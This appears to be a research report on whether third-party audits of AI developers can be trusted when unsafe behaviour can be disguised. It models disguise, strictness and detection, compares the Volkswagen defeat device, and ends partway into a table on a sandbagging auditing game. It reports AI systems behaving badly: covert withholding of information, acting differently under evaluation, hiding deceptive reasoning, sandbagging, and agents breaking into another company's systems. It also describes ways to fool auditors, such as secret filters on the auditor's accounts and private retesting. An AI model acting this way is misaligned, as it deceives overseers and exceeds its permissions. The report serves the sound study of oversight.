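# Can third-party audits of AI developers be trusted when unsafe output can be disguised?

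## Third-party audits and how they can go wrong

A third-party audit of an AI developer is an assessment of the developer's AI systems or safety practices by an outside organisation. The auditor compares its findings with a standard or claim set in advance, such as a law, the company's own published safety policy, or the claim that a model will refuse to help with a cyberattack. The idea comes from accounting. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) traces modern auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts, because shareholders needed a way to hold professional managers to account. Nearly everyone affected by the most capable AI systems has a similar need to hold to account the few companies that build them, usually called frontier developers.

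Passing an audit helps a developer release and sell its system. The public, including business customers, insurers and investors, reads the auditor's conclusions but mostly cannot repeat the work. Publishing everything would not solve this. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it shows that information to outsiders and has them publish reasoned conclusions.

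Government's role is the least settled. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors examine developers while public authorities set minimum requirements, accredit the auditors and enforce consequences for negligent audits, much as they do for company accounts. The White House has preferred that the industry police itself, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary document at the White House that includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

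### What an auditor examines

An auditor can examine a model's output by giving the model questions or scenarios and grading the responses. It can examine the safeguards around the model, such as filters that block requests for help with a bioweapon, or monitors that flag misbehaviour by AI agents inside the company. Or it can examine the company: who approves a release, how well staff protect the model from theft, and what happens when an employee raises a concern.

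A good result on a model test is weak evidence that the company operates safely. Brundage and colleagues warn against treating one component as if it stood for the whole, and note that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the finished model, shortly before release, could not have caught this, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an auditor that was seeking a role inside developers at the time, so it had an interest in the argument, but its point about timing does not depend on that interest. Yet Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, outside assessments focused mostly on what models can do and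 tend to do, with comparatively little on how companies govern risk.

Producing test results is also different from judging evidence that somebody else produced. Buck, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, calls these fact generation and evidence analysis, and thinks it odd that so much of the auditing literature, Brundage and colleagues included, doesn't distinguish them. The nonprofit METR generates facts when it measures whether a model has dangerous capabilities, but it was judging Anthropic's argument when it reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio does both kinds of work. It tests models' biological capabilities, and it is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

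Buck suspects that in the period of greatest risk, outsiders will generate only a small share of the relevant facts and the company will report the rest. If so, an audit can go wrong either because the system behaves differently in front of the tester or because the developer hands over an incomplete record. An auditor that only analyses evidence can approve an unsafe system even if its reasoning is flawless.

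By late 2026, METR was working inside Anthropic and had an agreement with OpenAI, under contracts that differ in what METR can see and publish. METR says it takes no funding from the developers. SecureBio and Faculty, Accenture's AI business, were also working with Anthropic. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the firms that have an agreement with OpenAI. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have also tested models before release.

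### Strictness is not eyesight

A house survey illustrates the terms. A buyer sends a surveyor to check a house for damp. The *strictness* of the surveyor's standard is how dry the house must be to pass. She might allow a damp patch the size of a hand, or none at all. The seller of a damp house can dry out the wall, which is expensive, or cheaply paint over the stain the day before the survey. Painting over it is *disguise*, because it makes the wall look dry without drying it. The surveyor gives a *false pass* if she approves a damp house, and a *false fail* if she rejects a dry one because of an old coffee stain.

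A surveyor who checks for damp by eye will pass a wall whose damp patch has been painted over, however strict her standard, because she can't see the patch. A moisture meter would let her detect it without changing the standard.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 houses are damp. Working by eye, the surveyor rejects 90% of houses with an open stain, 10% of those with a painted-over stain and 5% of dry ones. A stricter standard raises her rejection rate to 99% for open stains and 10% for dry houses, but leaves it at 10% for painted-over stains. If she instead keeps the old standard and uses a meter, she rejects 80% of the houses with painted-over stains.

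| Situation | Houses that pass | Damp houses among them | Share damp |
|---|---|---|---|
| No seller paints | 78 | 2 | 2.6% |
| Every seller of a damp house paints | 94 | 18 | 19% |
| They all paint, and the standard is stricter | 90 | 18 | 20% |
| They all paint, and the surveyor has a meter | 80 | 4 | 5% |

Before the survey, the buyer faced a 20% risk of damp. Once sellers paint over the damp, a pass barely changes that risk. Under the stricter standard, a pass does not change it at all, because the surveyor rejects dry houses exactly as often as painted ones. The stricter standard still helps against sellers who have not painted, and it may persuade some of them to repair the wall, but it may also lead some to paint over the damp instead.

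Suppose a standard requires a model to refuse 99 of every 100 requests for help with a weapon, and the developer quietly runs stronger filters on the accounts it gives the auditor. If the auditor raises the requirement to 999 in 1,000, the developer can strengthen those filters further. The auditor can detect the difference, even under the original standard, by sending the same requests from ordinary customer accounts. Brundage and colleagues similarly separate standards from assurance levels, which describe how much the auditor takes on trust.

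### Volkswagen

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes how Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that detected an emissions test and turned on the full emissions controls only during the test. The cars met the standard in the laboratory, but on the road they emitted nitrogen oxides, a serious health concern, at up to 40 times the permitted level. Such software is a defeat device under US law, which prohibits it.

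According to the Justice Department's account, as reported by Good Morning America, two Volkswagen employees allegedly created the device in 2006 after failing to design a diesel engine that would meet strict new US emissions standards and still appeal to consumers. The device could work because the official test was regular enough for software to recognise.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the scheme when they discovered that emissions on the road did not match emissions in testing, the Los Angeles Times (2017) reported. Volkswagen denied using a defeat device, then admitted it in September 2015, after seven model years of cars had gone on sale. A tighter legal limit would have made the laboratory test harder to pass but left emissions on the road unmeasured. The EPA seems to have drawn that lesson, because a week after it formally accused the company, it announced that it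 would screen for defeat devices in its compliance programmes.

Volkswagen eventually pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements, and agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy* describes the scheme as decade-long. The company paid another $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, and the Los Angeles Times put the total cost of the scandal at about $21 billion.

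The Volkswagen case differs from AI auditing in two ways. The regulator was enforcing a numerical limit, while an AI auditor often has no agreed number to enforce. Anyone could also buy the car and drive it, which is how university researchers caught a company that regulators had missed. Outsiders cannot do that with a model that a developer runs only internally. No frontier AI developer is known to have cheated on a test as Volkswagen did, but the case is a reason to design audits on the assumption that one might.

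### When nobody intended it

A system can also come to behave differently in tests than in use without anyone designing it to. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers evolved digital organisms and wanted to avoid those that replicated quickly. They checked replication rates during particular episodes, and the organisms evolved to replicate quickly at all other times, because the selection procedure favoured whatever passed the check. In another case, a simulated robotic hand trained on human approval ended up only appearing to grasp an object, because that was enough to win approval.

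Training a language model can work the same way, since it rewards good behaviour in the situations that somebody grades. Researchers now worry about test-aware models, which behave differently when the input looks like an evaluation. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI's study with Apollo Research, measured how often OpenAI's models took "covert actions", meaning deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. After special training, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI added that the results might partly reflect models getting better at recognising evaluations. We can't tell from these figures alone how much of the roughly thirtyfold reduction would hold outside the test.

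More recent work suggests that the problem is modest but getting harder to observe. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. When users appeared to work at AI companies, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes wrote in their intermediate reasoning that they recognised the user, which gave researchers something to look for, but newer models no longer do. Models can behave this way without scheming, and Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current systems are not gaming their tasks for any long-term goal. An auditor faces the same practical difficulty either way, because users will get different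 behaviour from what it measured.

The developer can benefit from this gap without having done anything dishonest. It passes the audit as it would have by disguising unsafe output, but it doesn't have to build special software to do so. An investigator would therefore find no such software and no engineer who could testify about it. If the gap is discovered later, the company can truthfully say that it was unintended.

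Ordinary development can widen the gap between how a model behaves under test and how it behaves in use. A developer runs a test, finds a failure, trains the model further and runs the test again, and a change that improves behaviour only under test will look like a repair. Kovařík and colleagues cite a case in which o3, after training penalised signs of deceptive reasoning, stopped showing the signs but kept the undesirable behaviour. Developers have limited reason to look for such problems, since finding one could delay a release. Some do look, and OpenAI published the caveat to its own results. But a company that knows its model behaves better under test, and submits it without telling the auditor, is disguising the model's behaviour, even if it did not deliberately build the model to behave that way.

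The distinction also matters for remedies. The threat of a fine may deter a company from building a defeat device, but it does much less to close a gap the company does not know about, unless the company is liable whether or not it knew.

### When does a pass carry information?

Kovařík and colleagues use an example to show how much passing a set of tests can appear to prove. A company thinks its AI coding assistant is equally likely to be aligned, meaning that it aims to write secure code, or misaligned. A misaligned assistant would write vulnerable code 1% of the time. The company runs 1,000 tests and finds nothing wrong. The probability that a misaligned assistant would pass all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so the odds that this one is misaligned drop from even to less than 1 in 20,000.

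That calculation assumes that the 1% rate applies both in testing and in use. If the misaligned system instead writes secure code whenever it is tested and vulnerable code 1% of the time afterwards, it is certain to pass all 1,000 tests, just as an aligned system is. The odds then stay even, and would do so even after a million tests of the same kind. Over the 10,000 uses in the example, a misaligned system would produce about 100 pieces of vulnerable code.

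Passing an audit is evidence that a system is safe only to the extent that an unsafe system would have been more likely to fail, even after everything the developer or the training process had done to make it look safe. To judge this, readers of an audit report need to know more than the result. They also need to know how well the auditor could detect an unsafe system that looked safe, and whether the developer had found it easier to make the system look safe than to make it safe.

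## How strictness and the cost of disguise shape a developer's choice

A developer with an unsafe system can submit it as it is, disguise the unsafe output, or fix the system. Economists have studied parts of this choice for decades, but no published model seems to include both an auditor who chooses how strict to be and an AI developer who pays to disguise unsafe output. The model below combines the two as an illustration. Its numbers are invented, so it can show how the incentives interact but not how large they are for any real developer.

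### A simple model

The analysis assumes that a failed audit always blocks deployment. The developer knows that its system is unsafe, knows how the auditor works, and chooses the option that benefits it most on average. If the auditor fails a disguised system, it has also found the disguise, and the developer may face a penalty.

| Symbol | Meaning | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| V | What the developer gains by deploying | 100 |
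| F | Cost of making the system safe | 30 |
| k | Cost of the disguise, before any penalty | 5 |
| u | Chance that the audit fails unsafe output submitted openly | 0.1 |
| d | Chance that the audit fails unsafe output in disguise | 0.2 |
| a | Chance that the audit fails a safe system | 0.05 |
| e | Chance that detected disguise leads to punishment | 0.1 |
| P | Size of the penalty | 200 |

Submitting the system openly yields an expected (1 − u)V, because the developer gets the full value V unless the auditor fails the system. Disguising it yields (1 − d)V − k − d·e·P, which is the expected value of passing minus the cost of the disguise and the expected penalty. Fixing it yields (1 − a)V − F, since even a safe system sometimes fails the audit.

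With the starting values, the developer's payoff is 90 for submitting openly, 71 for disguise and 65 for fixing. The standard is so lenient that the developer has no reason to hide anything.

Now suppose that the auditor adopts a stricter standard and u rises to 0.5. The payoff from submitting openly falls to 50, while disguise still yields 71 and fixing 65. The developer therefore disguises the system, so the stricter standard has discouraged honesty about an unsafe system without making the system any safer.

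The developer switches to disguise at u = 0.29. Just below that point, 71% of unsafe systems pass, and just above it 80% do, so a slightly stricter audit lets more unsafe systems through. Other numbers would also produce a jump in the pass rate, because disguise costs money and risks a penalty, and a developer will switch to it only if it raises the chance of passing. The strict standard is still a modest improvement on the original, under which 90% passed.

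### When fixing pays better than disguise

Fixing beats disguise when (1 − a)V − F is greater than (1 − d)V − k − d·e·P. Rearranging gives:

k > F + aV − d(V + eP)

The first two terms on the right are the full cost of the honest route, including the value lost when the auditor wrongly fails a safe system. The last term is the developer's expected loss if it relies on disguise. With the starting values, the right-hand side is 30 + 5 − 24 = 11. A developer whose disguise costs more than 11 will fix the system, provided the standard is also strict enough (u above 0.35) to make fixing better than submitting openly.

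Strictness on open output, u, does not appear in this inequality. It can push the developer away from submitting openly, but it does not determine whether the developer then chooses fixing or disguise. A stricter standard usually also raises a, the chance that a safe system fails, which makes fixing less attractive. For example, a developer with k = 15 prefers fixing, with a payoff of 65, to disguise, with a payoff of 61. If the standard becomes so strict that a reaches 0.2, the payoff from fixing falls to 50 while the payoff from disguise stays at 61, so the developer switches to disguise.

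| Standard | Disguise cost | Submit openly | Disguise | Fix | Chance that an unsafe system is deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (u = 0.1, a = 0.05) | 5 | **90** | 71 | 65 | 90% |
| Strict (u = 0.5, a = 0.05) | 5 | 50 | **71** | 65 | 80% |
| Strict (u = 0.5, a = 0.05) | 15 | 50 | 61 | **65** | 0% |
| Very strict (u = 0.9, a = 0.2) | 15 | 10 | **61** | 50 | 80% |

At k = 15, strictness works only when u is above 0.35 and a is below 0.09. At k = 5, no values of u and a make it work. Even if the auditor never failed a safe system, the developer would get 70 from fixing and 71 from disguise.

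Better detection of disguise has a much larger effect here. If d rises from 0.2 to 0.25, the threshold for k falls from 11 to 5, so the developer with the cheap disguise becomes indifferent between disguising unsafe output and fixing the system. If d rises any further, it chooses the fix.

A larger prize, V, can push the developer towards either fixing the system or disguising its unsafe output. If the auditor fails disguised systems more often than safe ones, a higher V favours fixing, because a developer that relies on disguise has more to lose, and it favours disguise if the auditor fails safe systems more often. The house surveyor with the stricter standard was equally likely to fail either kind, so V made no difference to the choice.

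Developers would also differ in their disguise costs. Suppose ten of them have unsafe systems, with disguise costs of 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20. Under the lenient standard, they all submit openly and nine systems pass on average. Under the strict standard (with a still at 0.05), the five with disguise costs above 11 fix their systems and the other five disguise theirs, and four of those pass. The strict standard therefore more than halves the number of unsafe systems deployed, although it causes all the disguise. Whether it is better overall depends on how many developers have low disguise costs and how much harder the disguised systems are to catch later.

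A model may behave better under test than in use without anyone intending it. The cost of disguise, k, is then zero, and there is no penalty if the law punishes only deliberate disguise. The developer's expected payoff is 80 if it leaves the gap alone and 65 if it closes the gap. Closing it has the higher payoff only if the auditor fails more than 35% of such systems.

### The nearest models of AI auditing

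The published models closest to this one leave out either paid disguise or the possibility that it succeeds. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) concludes that audits and fines lead AI providers to invest more in safety, though this lowers profits and may reduce adoption. It assumes that enforcement is perfect and that a regulator can create a proper audit procedure by setting large enough fines. In the illustration, that would mean setting d and e to 1, and nobody would then pay for a disguise. The conclusion is reasonable where disguise can't fool the auditor, but it doesn't help otherwise.

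*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) is about machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. The auditor chooses how intensively to inspect, the AI operator chooses how thoroughly to unlearn, and neither sees the other's decision. The operator can unlearn poorly and risk a fine, but it has no separate option of paying to look compliant.

In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), a vendor chooses both how auditable its system is and how much harm it prevents. Auditability costs money, so the vendor can save money by leaving its system hard to inspect and doesn't have to buy a disguise. That nearly reverses the role of k, the cost of disguise. The paper's assumption may fit large AI models better, because their workings are obscure unless somebody makes an effort to expose them. If so, k could be zero or even negative, and the illustration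 is too optimistic.

*Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) describes an auditor that monitors several statistics about harm, adding random noise to each to protect people's privacy. The auditor announces in advance how much noise it will add to each statistic and how often it will follow up on each one. The developer then shifts its safety work towards the harms that the auditor can observe well, and the remaining harm concentrates where the auditor sees least. This shows a weakness in the illustration, which assumes that fixing makes the whole system safe. A real developer could fix only what the auditor will check, which may be cheaper than a full repair or a disguise.

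### How much detection is enough

Thresholds like the one in the illustration also appear in work on other kinds of audit. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies people who may lie to an agency to receive a larger payment. In one example, half of the people are entitled to 1 and half to 2, and the penalty for falsely claiming 2 is 4. If the agency audits a share p of the claims for 2, a liar can expect 2 − 4p, while an honest person with the lower entitlement gets 1. Lying therefore pays better when p is below one quarter, so everyone with the lower entitlement lies below that rate and nobody does above it.

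The agency's payoff jumps at the same point, from about 0.25 to almost 1.9. At exactly one quarter, people are indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and Das and colleagues assume that they then choose whichever is worse for the agency. The agency should therefore audit slightly more than the threshold. An AI auditor would need a wider margin because it can only guess at the developer's costs.

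Das and colleagues' setting is simpler than an AI audit. A person with the lower entitlement cannot acquire the higher one, so the setting has no equivalent of fixing an unsafe AI system. Lying costs nothing apart from the penalty, and an audit always exposes a lie. Das and colleagues leave audits that make mistakes to later work. The assumption of error-free audits matters for their finding that harsher penalties never reduce the agency's payoff or social welfare, because such audits never punish an honest person.

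The published model closest to the illustration is about lenders and similar decision makers. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026), a lender chooses both a scoring rule, including the pass mark, and how likely it is to detect fakes. Applicants can fake their way to the pass mark or genuinely improve. In the paper's running example, an applicant who falls short can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, inflate their reported assets for 0.2, or inflate their reported income for 0.3. An applicant who is caught loses the loan and pays a penalty, which together leave them worse off by 2 than an accepted applicant.

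If the lender detects 5% of fakes, inflating assets costs 0.2 plus an expected loss of 0.1. The total of 0.3 is half the price of the credential, so the applicant fakes. If the lender detects 40%, faking costs 1.0 in total, so the applicant earns the credential instead. In general, the applicant stops faking once the chance of detection multiplied by the loss if caught at least equals the saving from faking.

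The developer's choice between disguise and fixing follows the same rule. It loses V + eP, or 120, if caught, and saves F + aV − k, or 30, by disguising the system. With d = 0.2, the expected loss is 24, so the developer does better by disguising the system. To remove that advantage, the auditor would have to detect 25% of disguised systems. This threshold would be about 17% if the disguise cost 15 and about 29% if it were free.

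When disguise becomes cheaper, detection therefore has to improve. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) reaches a similar result for a regulator and a firm that can redesign its conduct. When AI makes redesign cheaper for the firm, deterring it takes more monitoring. The paper adds that if staff must review every case an automated monitor flags, an inadequate investment in monitoring can overwhelm them without deterring anyone, and that the rate of false alarms matters as much as the rate of detection.

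An auditor must also consider every route a developer could take. Suppose that the lender raises detection to 40% for assets but leaves it at 5% for income. Inflating income costs 0.3 plus an expected 0.1, which is still less than the credential is worth, so the applicant inflates income instead. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that dividing a fixed inspection budget among many overlapping routes is computationally hard in general, because closing one route may achieve nothing until the others are closed too. In the illustration, k and d should therefore describe the best disguise still available. An auditor that checks its own account for secret filters raises the cost of disguise only slightly if the developer can cheaply train the model to recognise tests.

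### Audits that accuse the honest

Auditors who catch more fakes also tend to accuse more honest people, so more auditing is not always better. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti examine a case where some applicants qualify and the others can only fake. They show that, under a mild condition, decisions are most accurate when detection is just high enough to deter faking.

Some invented numbers show why. Half of the applicants qualify, acceptance is worth 1, a fake costs 0.2, and being caught makes an applicant worse off by 2, as before. The auditor wrongly flags honest applicants one fifth as often as it catches fakers. Faking stops at a detection rate of 40%. The lender makes the right decision about 66% of applicants just below that rate and 96% at it. At 100% detection, accuracy falls to 90%, because nobody is faking by then and the extra audits only flag honest applicants.

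The illustration also has a limit on how strict an auditor should be, but for a different reason. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's extra audits catch more fakes, but they cause harm through false accusations once faking has stopped. In the illustration, a stricter standard catches no more disguised systems and makes the honest route less rewarding, which brings disguise back.

False accusations also affect the choice between catching more offenders and punishing them harder. Applicants respond only to the detection rate multiplied by the penalty, so detecting 10% of fakes with a penalty of 20 deters as well as detecting 20% with a penalty of 10. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a firm which doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers heavy penalties and little detection, because detection is expensive. A planner who counts that harm prefers milder penalties and more detection. When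 they assume that the harm grows with the square of the penalty, the planner's best penalty doesn't depend on how much people save by faking, so the planner should detect more fakes where faking saves more.

In the illustration, the developer of a safe system never pays a penalty, even if the system fails the audit. If regulators can't tell a wrongly failed safe system from a disguised one and punish both, the threshold becomes F − (d − a)(V + eP). With the starting values, this only raises it from 11 to 12. But if the auditor fails safe and disguised systems equally often, the threshold is F. A larger penalty would then do nothing to favour fixing, because the developer would face it just as often after fixing the system.

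Some experimental evidence suggests that frequent audits work better than rare ones even when the expected penalty is the same. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) trained language models on an imperfect automatic reward and checked a share of the outputs against a more reliable one. It compared checking 2% of outputs with a penalty of 50, 5% with a penalty of 20, and 20% with a penalty of 5. A judge preferred the model's answers about 4 percentage points more often with 20% of outputs checked than with 2%. The rare, severe audits barely beat no audits on this measure, at 67.2% against 66.6%, although they did better on another.

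This is weak evidence about companies, because each of these conditions had only three training runs, and a model in training learns from penalties it has received, whereas a company's lawyers can read about a fine before the company incurs one. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about the illustration's penalty, which deters only through a small chance of a large fine.

### Tests that can be falsified

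Economists have also asked how to design a contract or test when somebody can falsify what it measures at a cost. In *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, Lacker and Weinberg (1989) study two people who share a risk when one of them can falsify the outcome at a cost. For a broad class of costs, the best contract that prevents falsification is flat over low outcomes and then rises less than one-for-one. Faking a slightly better outcome gains little under such a contract because that outcome earns only slightly more.

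A pass-or-fail audit does the opposite, since the developer gains nothing until it reaches the pass mark and everything once it does. Lacker and Weinberg's result suggests expanding a developer's permissions gradually as its audit results improve, for example by allowing a limited release first. That would weaken the temptation to disguise a system that falls just short, but also the incentive to fix it, so it's not obvious that the public would be safer.

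*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) models a situation closer to an audit. An agent wants approval and can covertly falsify its true state at a cost. A receiver wants to approve only agents that meet a baseline standard. The best test for the receiver sets a stricter standard than the baseline but also gives agents below the baseline some chance of approval.

An invented example makes this clearer. Suppose a system needs a true score of 80 out of 100 to be acceptable, approval is worth 30 to its developer, and falsifying the score costs 1 per point. If the pass mark is 80, the developer of a system with a true score of 60 can get it approved at a cost of 20, which is less than approval is worth. If the pass mark is 100, the cost rises to 40, so the developer doesn't try. The developer of a system with a true score of 85 would still falsify the 15 points needed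 to pass, and the receiver wants that system approved because it is acceptable.

A system with a true score of 75 is still a problem, because its developer can falsify a score of 100 at a cost of 25 and come out 5 ahead, and the pass mark can't go above 100. So the receiver approves systems that show a score of 75 one time in five. That chance of approval is worth 6 to the developer, more than the 5 gained by falsifying. The receiver accepts a few bad systems so that developers don't disguise the rest as perfect.

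In this theory, strictness does deter disguise, because disguise costs more the further a system falls short of the standard. The illustration leaves this out by holding the cost of disguise, k, fixed. If the stricter standard raised that cost from 5 to 12, the payoff from disguise would be 64 and the developer would fix the system instead. Which assumption is more realistic depends on the method of disguise. Falsifying records one by one costs more as the standard rises, while secret filters on the auditor's account may cost about the same however high the required refusal rate.

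Under Perez-Richet and Skreta's test, acceptable systems also have to falsify to pass, so evidence of falsification doesn't prove that a system is unsafe. In an earlier version of the paper, Perez-Richet and Skreta describe the receiver's best test as inefficient because the falsification can be very costly to the agent. An AI audit built this way might lead careful developers to polish their results with money they could have spent on safety.

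The receiver can do better if it can detect falsification. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that it can then lower the value of suspicious results, which makes falsification less rewarding even without a fine. This requires a test that reports more than a pass or a fail. An auditor could give less weight to a perfect refusal rate if the model's behaviour on ordinary customer accounts looked different.

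### Which results depend on the assumptions

The inputs to a developer's payoff comparison could be wrong. The developer acts on the detection rate it expects, so if it underestimates d, it may choose disguise when fixing would have had a higher payoff. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti note that in their one-off model, keeping audits secret does not increase deterrence if people then underestimate the chance of detection. Repeated audits could work differently, because an auditor could build a reputation and a developer could learn what the auditor misses.

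The illustration also treats strictness as something that can be set at will, and leaves out the reasons an auditor might prefer to be lenient. It also assumes that the auditor can stop every system it fails. Without that power, the developer would have less reason either to disguise unsafe output or to repair the system.

The most important assumption is that strictness raises u and a but leaves d unchanged. This is reasonable if a stricter standard only raises the pass mark, for example by requiring a higher refusal rate, but less so if it also requires better evidence. Brundage and colleagues write that audits which reproduce a company's own tests and sample its processes could still miss long-running concealment, undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud. They expect that audits with much deeper access would detect most concealment and corner-cutting. A law that demanded a higher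 pass mark and deeper access would raise u and d together.

A small increase in d would reverse the main result. When u rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the developer with k = 5 switched to disguise because d stayed at 0.2. If d had also risen, to 0.26, disguise would have yielded 63.8 and fixing 65, so the developer would have made the system safe under the same strict standard.

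## How well auditors detect concealed behaviour

In the illustration, a developer fixes an unsafe system only if disguising its output costs more than a threshold. That threshold falls as auditors get better at detecting disguise. No published study appears to measure the cost of disguise or the detection rate for a real frontier developer. Researchers have instead estimated the cost of gaming audits of small decision-making models, and tested whether auditors can find behaviour that other researchers planted in language models.

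### What it costs to game an audit

The most direct estimate of the effort an audit requires comes from audits for discrimination. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) considers a company whose model makes yes-or-no decisions about people. The auditor has black-box access, meaning it can only submit cases and read the answers. It wants to measure the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in the share of people who get a yes. The company answers truthfully during the audit but may replace the model afterwards, as long as the new model gives the same answers on the cases the auditor checked.

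If a model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, an auditor can't use its answer about one person to infer its answer about anyone else. Godinot and colleagues prove that no method of choosing cases to check then does better than choosing at random. Before the audit, the difference between two groups' rates of yes answers could be anywhere from −1, where everyone in one group and no one in the other gets a yes, to +1, where the reverse is true. Checking 10% of each group narrows the width of that range from 2 to 1.8.

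Very flexible models often memorise their training data and do worse on new cases, so a company that makes its model flexible enough to be hard to audit might lose accuracy. To measure this loss, the researchers trained four families of models, ranging from simple linear models to combinations of many decision trees, on three datasets under 500 settings. Within each family, they compared the most accurate setting with the hardest to audit. The difference in accuracy was below 1% except for decision trees and linear models on the smallest dataset, which covered 395 students.

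On the two larger datasets, however, even the hardest-to-audit linear models were easy to audit, so the company gained little by giving up a small amount of accuracy. The finding matters more for the flexible tree-based models, some of which were close to impossible to audit on the larger of the two datasets. Lost accuracy is only one part of k, which also includes the staff time and money that disguise takes. All these models were also tiny compared with a language model.

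Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much unfairness a company can add to its model after passing an audit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the audited model says yes to 300 of 500 people in one group and 250 of 500 in another, a gap of 10 percentage points. The company could widen the gap by reversing any of the 200 refusals in the first group or the 250 acceptances in the second. If the auditor checks 100 of these 450 decisions, the company can still reverse the other 350, which adds 70 points to the gap. If the auditor checks 300, the company can add 30 points.

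This is the best the auditor can do, because every question tests a case that the company would want to change. Verma and colleagues show that the company can change more of the model's answers if the auditor's sample must also accurately represent the original model, since the auditor then has to use some questions on other cases. In their experiments with real classifiers, the company could add less unfairness than the theory allows, and a larger audit reduced that amount but did not eliminate it.

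*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) concludes that a company may be able to hide unfairness from an ordinary black-box audit by falsifying a small number of its answers. For example, suppose an auditor checks 500 people from each of two groups, and honest answers would show acceptance rates of 60% and 40%. If the rules allow a gap of 10 percentage points, changing 50 of the 1,000 answers would bring the company within the limit.

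These results suggest that k can be low when the model is flexible and the auditor sees only its answers. This may also be true of language models, which are very flexible, but none of these papers tested that.

### Tailoring to a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, shows what some developers do when a test matters to them and they can choose which results to publish. Users type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard ranks models by these votes, so this case concerns performance, not safety.

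Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the leaderboard's organisers let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Singh and colleagues also warn that the version on the leaderboard may differ from the one the public can use, which was the issue in the 2025 dispute over Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. They accept that there can be good reasons for private testing. They disclose that several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

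The benefit of private testing is less clear. The paper puts the simulated gain at about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Its live experiment is better evidence. The researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference was probably luck, but a company that published only the higher score would still have ranked several places higher. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

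A safety audit would have the same weakness if a developer could try repeatedly and report only a success. Suppose an auditor fails an unsafe system 80% of the time. If attempts were independent, a developer who made ten in private would have an 89% chance of passing at least once. Attempts with similar versions would not be fully independent, so the real advantage would be smaller.

Singh and colleagues also tested what a developer gains by training on data from the leaderboard. When they raised that data's share of a model's training data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a closely related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. It showed only limited improvement on other tasks, so the higher score would overstate how much better the model was in general.

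### A game of hidden abilities

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring d, the disguise detection rate, for language models. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. Developers choose safeguards partly by testing whether a model can do something dangerous, so a model that seems less capable may get weaker safeguards.

The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size audited them without knowing how the red team had made them. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, and Oak only on a set of hacking challenges. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, hid nothing, although the red team gave Baobab and Maple odd but harmless habits,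 such as switching between languages.

The blue team could examine the models' answers and internal workings, and could compare the models with a weaker one that it knew to be honest. It had 160 person-hours for a first phase, in which it was not allowed to train the models. Training was allowed in the second phase, which had 80 person-hours. After each phase, the team estimated how likely each model was to be sandbagging.

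| Model | Truth | Estimate without training | Estimate with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

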